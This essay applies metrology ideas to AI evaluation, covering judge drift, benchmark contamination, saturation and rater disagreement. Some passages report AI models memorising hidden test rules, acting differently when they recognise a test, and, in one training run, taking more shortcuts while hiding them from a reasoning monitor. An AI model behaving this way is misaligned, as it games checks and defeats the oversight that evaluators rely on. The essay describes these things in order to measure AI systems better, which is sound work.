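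The guidance does not set a minimum level of agreement between judge and people, or say how often to repeat the validation. It also does not explain how to connect old and new scores when a provider withdraws the judge. The Network excluded the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excluded tests of AI agents, of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, so the guidance does not formally cover either of the January exercises. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

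One recommendation resembles a small interlaboratory comparison. Evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state. They are supposed to make this comparison with their exploratory set, which could be as small as two to five items according to the document. That is too few to detect even a large drop reliably, since a model whose success rate has fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least four out of five items right about a third of the time.

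### Scales tied to fixed points

Examiners have long had to compare scores from tests with different questions, and one method is to include some of the same questions in both tests. Suppose two groups of pupils sit different 100-question tests that share 20 questions, and both groups average 15 on the shared questions. The groups are probably about equally able, so if the first averages 70 overall and the second 66, the second test is about 4 points harder, and the examiners add 4 points to its scores.

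This method holds the shared questions fixed and assumes their difficulty hasn't changed. If some of them leak, the second group looks more able than it is, so the examiners overestimate the new test's difficulty and add too many points. They therefore drop shared questions that have become unusually easy or hard. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend a similar mixture for AI benchmarks, with stable anchor questions, private new questions, and dated releases.

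Examiners sometimes revise the scale as well. The SAT, a US college admissions test, expressed scores relative to students who had taken it in 1941. By the 1990s the average verbal score was far below the original average of 500. In 1995 the College Board reset the scale using a recent group of students and published tables for converting old scores.

The research group Epoch AI faces a harder version of the problem, because most AI models have taken only some of the available benchmarks. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from whatever scores exist. These estimates have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes two points, much as Celsius thermometers once used the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. If a model's estimated ability is a, its index is

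130 + 20 × (a − a_Sonnet) / (a_GPT-5 − a_Sonnet)

Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 2.5 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an index of 160. Then results from another benchmark raise GPT-5's estimate to 2.2. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, and the newer model falls to 155 although the model itself has not changed. The same thing could happen with the metal kilogram. Anyone quoting an index value should therefore say when Epoch calculated it.

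METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests a model on the same tasks, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR holds the tasks and the human times fixed. In January 2026, it enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its testing software. It re-estimated the time horizons of earlier models under the new conditions so that the trend would not combine results from two different instruments.

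The hour is an exact unit, but the time people take to complete a task depends on whom METR timed and how familiar they were with the work. If METR had instead timed staff who knew the software, and they had taken half as long on every task, every model's horizon would also be half as long. The time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same, because halving every horizon leaves their ratios unchanged. If the recorded human times were too long only for the long tasks, the doubling time would be wrong as well.

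When teams have to replace a judge, they can use the same approach by having the old and new judges score the same stored outputs while both are available. Zhang and Yang's experiments showed that the old scores can be converted only if both judges rank the outputs in roughly the same order.

### What the measurement institutes are doing

In January 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national metrology institute, announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement as part of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The Centre launched on 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists three areas of work: the measurement science behind AI testing, support for companies that develop and try out new assurance methods, and coordination among the organisations involved. The first includes ways to define what a test measures and quantify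 its uncertainty.

The Centre is still at an early stage. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes a call for evidence, open until 9 October, meant to help NPL decide which testing problems to address first. Comparisons between laboratories would suit NPL well because national metrology institutes already know how to run them. NPL could, for example, circulate an open model and a set of stored transcripts, then publish each laboratory's results and stated uncertainty.

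In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is responsible for this work. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI founded the Network in November 2024 and has drafted its own best practices for automated benchmark evaluations (NIST AI 800-2). The Network based its July document partly on that draft.

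CAISI also supplied an instrument for the joint cybersecurity test, although the United States is not listed among the participants. The UK, the EU and Australia used CAISI's version of Cybench, the harder of the two benchmarks, and the agent software that came with it. Sharing the software removed one source of disagreement between their results, but it also meant that comparing those results could not have revealed a fault in the software.

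## Why fixed tests and monitors lose accuracy over time

Machinists check their instruments with gauge blocks, which are steel blocks of known length. A block can stay useful for decades, partly because the parts in a workshop can't learn from it. But an AI system can learn the answers to a test, and the test then stops measuring what it used to. A fixed set of questions or records can also lose accuracy because systems become too capable for it, because everyday work changes, or because systems behave differently when they are being measured.

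### Test items in the training data

A test is contaminated if a system has trained on its items or their answers. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores on published items with scores on altered or new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a comparison for 89 coding tasks. The makers of the MaxxBench benchmark changed each task slightly, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the grading tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

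The alterations may have made some tasks harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. A model trained before the original tasks came out would be a useful control. If its score fell just as far, difficulty would be the more likely cause. Developers can also raise a score by training on similar tasks, without using any test items.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses another check, hiding part of each question and testing whether a model can fill it in. Three leading models guessed the hidden parts correctly much less often for newly generated questions than for those in existing benchmarks. Some of the new questions may have contained patterns that helped the models guess, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model had seen the question.

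What models write can be more direct evidence. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades agents with hidden tests, and one of its tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task mentions none. A model that knows choral music might guess the usual ranges, but an LLM judge found unstated hidden rules in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro kept applying such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guessing.

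The same paper's clearest results are for base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave four base models solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question, then wrote out the test's next questions in order, with their answers and even the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong.

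| Base model | Leaked items in HumanEval, a programming test | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last in the final column, but that column is a harsh measure because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. If ERNIE could have earned about 70% of its lost points that way, it would still be first. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may have trained on an item without reproducing it, and it can give false positives. WinoGrande is built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it. The method flagged 13% to 14% of that test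 as leaked for all four models.

Contamination helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding tests. The test consists of 500 real problems in open-source software, which OpenAI selected with expert engineers in 2024. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same. It had found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give the exact line numbers of the change.

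GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, which later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, so memorizing them could raise a score by about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, which was 6 points.

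*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, so the hard items provide most of the useful information. But memory apparently helped with the hardest items in the case of GPT-5.2's 31 tasks, so relying on this pattern is risky.

Anchor sets can leak too. Suppose a team publishes 200 anchors with their human labels, and the next version of its judge trains on them. The new judge might match those labels closely while scoring everything else more harshly. The product's scores would fall while the anchor readings held steady, so a team following the rule in *Who Drifted* would wrongly conclude that the product had changed. To reduce this risk, the team can keep the labels on its own computers, because the judge only needs the text of each anchor. It can also keep some anchors entirely private. If a new judge's scores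 shift on the private anchors but not on the public ones, the public ones have probably leaked.

### Tests that run out of range

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the systems people want to compare. Similarly, a kitchen scale that goes up to 5 kg can't show which of two heavier objects weighs more.

A fixed test can become too easy within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at its launch in March 2026 people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The adapted setup can't show whether OpenAI's next model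 is better, though the standard one still can for now. In March the test was too hard to show much about which leading model was best, because they all scored close to zero.

Ulurmak and Kurban define saturation as a benchmark's loss of ability to distinguish between the models of interest, so a benchmark can be saturated even when no model scores near 100%. They cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The share was only somewhat higher for benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than for those less than two years old (42.9%).

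Faulty test items can lower the highest score a model can fairly earn. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task did not request. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score was 80.9%, which left room for only about 3 points of improvement without passing flawed tasks.

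OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks were graded too leniently, but roughly a quarter of all the tasks had instructions or grading that were unfair to the model. A model that failed all of these unfair tasks would score at most about 75%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them through luck, good guesses or memory.

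A saturated test can still detect when a monitor gets worse. For example, a monitor might catch all 200 known-bad records every month until June and then catch only 180. The team can't use those records to choose between two monitors that both catch all 200, but it can keep them to detect declines and write harder ones for comparisons.

### Old items and new work

Old test items can lose a property that clinical chemists call commutability. A control sample is commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to real samples. Hospital laboratories check their instruments with manufactured control samples, which may contain preservatives or have been freeze-dried, and some measuring methods react to that treatment. Suppose two methods both read 5.0 for patients' blood samples, but for a control sample that lacks commutability, one reads 5.0 and the other 5.5. If the laboratory "corrects"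 the second method by subtracting 0.5, that method will report the patients' results as 4.5.

Petroleum laboratories have the same problem. ASTM D6299, their *Standard Practice for Applying Statistical Quality Assurance and Control Charting Techniques* (2020), warns that some instruments respond to the rest of a sample as well as to the property being measured. Accuracy on a pure compound may then not predict accuracy on actual fuel well.

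To test whether a control sample is commutable for two methods, chemists measure it and a few dozen patients' samples with both. The control is commutable if the difference between the methods is about the same for it as for the patients' samples.

A team could test an anchor set in the same way, using two judges as the methods. Suppose the current judge and a proposed replacement both score 200 anchors and 200 recent outputs. The replacement scores the anchors 0.02 lower on average and the recent outputs 0.10 lower, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 from item to item. Each average difference then has a standard uncertainty of 0.2/√200, or 0.014, and the gap between them has a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The gap is 0.08, four times its uncertainty, so the anchors are not commutable for these judges. Scores on the anchors would show only a fifth of the change that switching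 judges causes in scores for current work. Zhang and Yang ran a similar test when they compared anchors with a larger pool of proposals, and they found gaps in both directions.

The test requires no new human labels, so a team can repeat it as its product changes. For instance, anchors from agents that edited one file at a time may stop being commutable once the agents start directing teams of other agents. But both judges might misread the new work in the same way, and the difference between them would look normal, so a panel of people should occasionally replace one judge.

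### Systems that respond to being measured

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Related studies give a model the same requests in monitored and unmonitored conditions and compare its behaviour. Rauno Arike, replying to Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, mentions an evaluation by Meta in which Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a "huge" gap between the two conditions. Results depend heavily on the setup, and Ulurmak and Kurban want any claim about evaluation awareness to state the exact conditions, the number of cases and the scoring method. Developers have begun to check for evaluation awareness themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

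Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary sessions, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate will be 2.5%. If the next version recognises 90% of them and otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%. This would look like a fivefold improvement, even though nothing had changed for users. To correct for this, the tester would need to know how often each version recognises a test.

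Training can also weaken the link between what a monitor reads and what an agent does. Google's report describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
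| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that were taken silently rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

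The penalty is the likely cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the training process could not see the reasoning. However, this evidence comes from only one small pair of runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google gives up a direct way to train out bad reasoning, but the reasoning remains more useful as evidence.

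An anchor set would not have revealed this problem, because only the new model's reasoning had changed. A team would have needed other evidence, such as the solutions themselves, to notice it.

### Private items and NIST's sealed tests

Keeping test items private is the obvious defence against contamination. OpenAI recommends it and cites as an example its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. The company admits that this takes a lot of resources.

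Private items don't stay entirely private if the tester sends them to a model on its provider's servers. One solution is to bring the model to the tester. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme, begun in July 2026, in which developers can volunteer a model for testing in an isolated environment, on data the model has not seen. NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for everyone (NIST, 2026), and it does not intend the data for training, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The first tasks listed in NIST's *FAQs* concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. None tests an LLM judge or a monitor of AI agents, but the same arrangement could work for both.

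A private test set can stay unchanged for years, but outsiders can't confirm that it has or check it for faulty items. The SWE-bench audits show that many faults can survive expert review. To let outsiders confirm that the set hasn't changed, the keeper can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered an item. To help find faults, the keeper could let a few independent auditors read the items under a confidentiality agreement.

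Even a sealed test leaks information through its scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically score almost 4 points too high. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the result will be inflated, even though nobody has seen the questions. Limiting the number of submissions helps, and so does retesting the chosen version on items that weren't used to choose it.

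### Blind and double-blind checks

People also behave differently when they know that somebody is checking their work. ASTM D6299 cautions that when analysts know which samples are checks, or what the results should be, the laboratory may underestimate its usual scatter and bias. It therefore describes two precautions. In a blind submission, the analyst does not know the expected value. In a double-blind submission, the analyst also does not know that the sample is a check. (In medical trials, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who is receiving which treatment.)

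An ordinary anchor check on an LLM judge is already blind in this sense if the labels have not leaked. To make it double-blind, the team would have to send anchors in the same format as everyday work and mix them in at random times. Similarly, under the petroleum standard, laboratories should treat check samples like any others and avoid submitting them on a schedule that staff can predict.

Double-blind tests of an AI agent are harder, because the whole task has to look like real work. A task frozen in 2024 may mention old dates or software that nobody uses any more, which can reveal that it is a test. If the team updates those details, the task becomes a different item and its difficulty may change. Double-blind testing therefore loses some of the stability that makes a check standard useful.

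Laboratories sometimes resubmit samples they have already analysed, presenting them as new. A team could likewise rerun its monitor on last week's agent records, which still look current and need no human labels. If the new scores differ from the old ones by more than the monitor's noise floor, the monitor has changed. According to the standard, this method generally measures only precision, because such samples have no reference values.

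### Rotating the items

Replacing items regularly gives them less time to leak or become outdated. Petroleum laboratories have to replace their control material because testing uses it up. Under ASTM D6299, they prepare a new batch when no more than 20 analyses' worth of the old one is left. They then test both batches side by side, and a result for the new batch counts only if the old batch shows that the instrument is in control. After five valid results, the laboratory can draw provisional limits for the new batch. After at least 20, it checks that the scatter agrees with past experience and sets up a new chart, which it starts using when the old material runs out.

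An AI team could introduce new anchors in the same way, by having the judge score both sets for 20 rounds before the team retires the old one. The team could then no longer directly compare this year's readings with those from several years ago. Small shifts could also accumulate unnoticed. Suppose the judge becomes 0.3 points more lenient between one changeover and the next, which is too little for the chart to signal. Each new chart is centred on the judge's current scores, so the shift becomes part of the new baseline. After ten changeovers, the judge would be 3 points more lenient, and no chart would have signalled a change.

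Keeping a small core of the original items in use throughout would reveal those 3 points. Because the core items have the longest time to leak and fall behind current work, the team should keep them private and include them whenever it tests for commutability.

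## When people disagree about the reference behaviour

Frozen labels and a private core of old items keep a reference from changing, but people may have disagreed about the labels from the start. Mass laboratories don't face this problem, because they all accept the same definition of the kilogram. If ten people read a chatbot's reply and only six find it acceptable, a team that records the label "acceptable" has a stable reference that four of the ten reject. What the team should do depends on why those four raters disagree with the label.

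### Mistakes, vague rules and different standards

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three causes of disagreement among people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe. Raters can misapply an agreed rule, the rule can be vague, or raters can hold different views of what is harmful.

Suppose an airline forbids its chatbot from giving medical advice. A passenger with a cough asks whether she can fly, and the chatbot's long reply includes a sentence suggesting tea with honey. A rater who overlooks that sentence and passes the reply has made a mistake. If raters disagree about whether tea with honey counts as medical advice, the rule is vague. If they all agree that it counts, but some think a chatbot should be allowed to suggest harmless home remedies, they hold different standards.

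Adding raters helps with mistakes. If each rater applies the rule correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel of five will be right 94% of the time, and the majority of eleven 99%. A vote can't correct a misunderstanding that most of the panel shares, so the team also needs clear instructions and practice items. A vague rule needs a sharper definition, such as one that specifies whether home remedies count, to reduce the definitional uncertainty.

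Neither remedy resolves a difference in standards. If 60% of the public would accept the reply and 40% would not, a panel of five will vote to reject it 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. The larger panel reflects the majority view more reliably, but 40% of the public would still reject the reply.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether people disagree because a rule is vague or because they hold different standards. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a rule often requires a choice about values. The airline can't write its sentence about home remedies without deciding whether to allow them.

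A team can at least check whether the same people disagree each time. Suppose ten raters each label ten similar replies, and 40% of the labels are "unacceptable". If the raters disagree because of random mistakes, most will reject around four replies each. If four raters reject all ten and the other six reject none, the two groups are applying different rules. The team would then have to talk to them to find out whether clearer wording would get them to agree.

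### What a majority label can hide

Suppose an anchor set contains 100 replies in which a chatbot answers a hostile remark by changing the subject. For each reply, 60% of raters find this acceptable, so the majority label is "acceptable" for all 100. A judge estimates the percentage of people who would accept each reply, and passes the reply if the estimate is above 50%. Between January and June, the provider updates the judge.

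| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who accept the replies | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's average estimate | 58% | 95% |
| Replies the judge passes | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between the judge's estimate and the raters | 2 points | 35 points |

The judge's estimates have risen by 37 points, but a team that tracked only agreement with the majority label would see no change. If estimates for other replies rose by as much, the estimate for a reply that only 20% of people accept might go from 18% to 55%, and the judge would now pass it. A chart of the raw estimates would have shown the rise. To see that the judge had moved away from the raters, the team would also have needed the 60% figure, which the majority label leaves out.

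A majority label can make this kind of change look like progress. If the judge gave only verdicts, and passed 60 of the 100 replies in January and all 100 in June, its agreement with the majority label would rise from 60% to 100%. Welty and colleagues object to the usual practice of calling such a figure accuracy, because doing so treats the average or majority rating as the true value.

### Disagreement among safety raters

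Oesterling and colleagues looked for all three causes in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people labelled each of 350 chatbot conversations. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They made this mistake consistently, so recruiting more raters with the same misunderstanding would not have helped. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the guidelines did not settle whether they were.

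Safety ratings also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot spoke kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, about tea for a cough, college-educated raters labelled the reply unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

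Each of those examples is a single conversation. With so many possible rules and only 350 conversations, some differences between groups are probably due to chance. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused the differences. Still, for most groups, there were rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A judge tuned to the majority labels would learn to pass those conversations.

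Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if it breaks any of them. But their method only allows rules that make a verdict stricter, so the combined standard would not reflect the views of a group that finds the majority too strict.

How much people disagree depends on the subject. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a simulation of small panels rating AI-generated images. The simulation repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that the other panels marked safe. For explicit and violent images, the raters' age made no large difference.

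How much raters disagree also depends on the question. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters gave separate scores for how harmful an image was to themselves and to others. They agreed more about harm to others, and the gap between the two scores was larger among White raters than among other raters. If raters are asked only whether an image is "harmful", they have to choose which kind of harm to score, and what looks like a difference in values may partly result from the vague instruction.

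Choosing raters by age, sex and ethnicity captures these differences only roughly. According to the research that *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews, people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographic categories do. However, data on these values and habits are more expensive to collect.

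### Tests against written specifications

Some developers publish a document describing how their models should behave, which gives raters and judges a common text to apply. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently judges could apply it. They generated over 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two worthwhile aims, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Three leading models then judged whether a sample of replies from OpenAI's models complied with the Spec.

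Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average. If they had flagged replies at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this element of chance:

(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. Researchers usually call 0.42 moderate.

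Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. The Spec called for factual accuracy but was unclear on whether an omission could violate that requirement.

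In other cases the Spec contradicted itself. When a request had both dangerous and legitimate uses, helping could break a safety rule, and refusing could break the instruction to assume best intentions. All five OpenAI models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where their replies differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. These requests were meant to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

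OpenAI's own test uses everyday requests and gives the judge more guidance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. Each prompt has a short rubric that defines compliance. For example, when a developer tells a bot to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the rubric requires exactly one. GPT-5 Thinking judges each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply complies if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

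The rubrics narrow the measurand by recording OpenAI's decision in each case. Someone who thinks the user should get three haiku would score the same replies differently. People checked the rubrics against invented replies they had labelled themselves. That should catch a faulty rubric, but it may not reveal whether the judge, which was also the highest-scoring model, favours its own answers.

### What the "response drift" study measured

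Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used a narrower reference, a single expert answer to each question. Each of 47 people rated every answer that ten models gave to 62 open-ended questions, from 1 to 5, for how faithfully it matched the expert answer. A 5 counted as 0% deviation and a 1 as 100%. Eight models deviated by 78% to 81%. The other two, Claude and Gemini, deviated by 47% and 49%.

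"Drift" here means distance from a reference. The study did not test whether any model had changed over time, so its figures can't show whether a model or a judge has drifted in the metrological sense.

The distance from the reference is hard to interpret. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended question may have several valid answers, and that a correct one could get a low rating because its structure or emphasis differs from the reference. On the mathematics questions, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, deviated by 79.6%, equivalent to an average rating of 1.8 out of 5. GPT-5.2 does well on mathematics tests with definite answers, so many of these ratings probably reflect a different way of answering rather than a wrong result.

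Aledhari and colleagues argue that style alone cannot explain why two models did so much better. All the expert answers used the same neutral style, yet the gap between the two groups of models ranged from 0 to 73 points depending on the question. Measures of length and wording also didn't predict the ratings. This is good evidence against a simple preference for one format. But the raters' task was always to compare answers with the expert's, so we can't tell from the study how they would have rated an equally good answer on its own merits.

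The raters agreed well, partly because they had trained together and had to match expert ratings on at least 80% of practice items before starting. This training makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't show that other experts would have written the same answers. Welty and colleagues warn that adjusting guidelines to increase agreement can hide disagreements that are better left visible.

### References that people agreed on

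Metrologists also rely on references that people chose by agreement. To measure the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a small force, increases the force, and then returns to the small one. If the cone now sits h millimetres deeper than at the start, the hardness is

HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

On the Rockwell C scale, an extra depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. Other tests use a steel or carbide ball or a diamond pyramid, and conversions between the scales are only approximate. Engineers write "60 HRC" so that everyone knows which procedure they followed, and they don't need to decide which scale gives the true hardness.

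The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a similar approach for vaccines, hormones and antibodies whose biological activity laboratories can't express in ordinary units such as grams. It distributes samples from one batch of material and assigns them a value in International Units. In December 2020, for example, it assigned 250 units to each ampoule of a standard for antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. The number was arbitrary, but laboratories using different tests could report their results relative to the same material. When a batch runs low, WHO calibrates the replacement against it.

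Early thermometer makers had a harder problem. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they first had to agree on fixed points, and one early proposal was the melting point of butter. Even after they settled on the freezing and boiling points of water, thermometers with different liquids disagreed between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44. The makers couldn't find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without a thermometer they already trusted.

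In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this circle by asking which kind of thermometer gave consistent readings when its construction varied. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when filled with air at different densities, so Regnault preferred air. Their consistency did not prove them correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually used the theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance.

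An AI team could use Regnault's test to choose between two rubrics. It would give each rubric to several separately trained panels and prefer the one that the panels applied more consistently. But the test favours simple rules. If a rubric defined a harmful reply as one that contains a swear word, panels would agree almost perfectly, even though the definition is poor.

There may also never be a theory that settles disputes about values, as there was for temperature. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models often deal with matters where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Some philosophers believe moral questions do have correct answers, but they have no instrument whose reading their opponents would accept.

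The choice of reference also affects the model itself. Choosing the Rockwell scale over another hardness scale doesn't change the steel, but developers train models on their behaviour documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces such a document and explains that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". People who reject the standard therefore face both a model that follows it and scores they consider irrelevant.

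The WHO example carries over best, because it separates the unit from the decision. Laboratories can agree on how many units of antibody a sample contains while doctors still disagree about how many protect a patient. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a chatbot should give medical advice can usually agree on whether a reply names a dose. A team could count such replies and decide later whether they are acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues aimed for features of this kind, which record what a text contains without judging whether it is harmful. Some of their features were still matters of opinion, such as whether the chatbot was "kind and empathetic".

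### When a developer rewrites the specification

Behaviour documents change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Model Spec in less than a year:

| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New rules for agents; a new style of refusal that should be more helpful |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm extended to delusions and mania; a new section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant |
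| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules for handling false premises; outdated guidance for older models removed |

A flat refusal that complied with the Spec in August 2025 might have failed a month later because OpenAI had redefined the reference, even though the model and the judge had not changed. Like the 2019 redefinition of the kilogram, this change has a date and a published text. But metrologists chose the new kilogram to match the old one as closely as they could, while OpenAI revises the Spec partly to change the verdicts. The reference can also drift without being redefined, for example if raters gradually apply an unchanged rule more strictly. A team could check for this drift by having its current raters relabel some old items under the old text.

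Welty and colleagues hold that changed guidelines create a new instrument, so scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable. To connect them, a team can score both models under both versions. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Old specification | New specification |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82% | 76% |
| New model | 84% | 88% |

If the company had scored each model only against the specification in force at its release, it would have reported a rise from 82% to 88%. That rise combines the change in the model with the change in the specification, which alone lowers the old model's score by 6 points. The new model scores 2 points higher than the old one under the old specification and 12 points higher under the new one. Both comparisons are valid, just as economists can measure inflation using last year's shopping basket or this year's, so the team should report both.

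This works only if the team has kept the old model's replies and uses the same version of the judge for all four scores. A revision may also require new prompts, and the team has to run those on the old model before the provider withdraws it.

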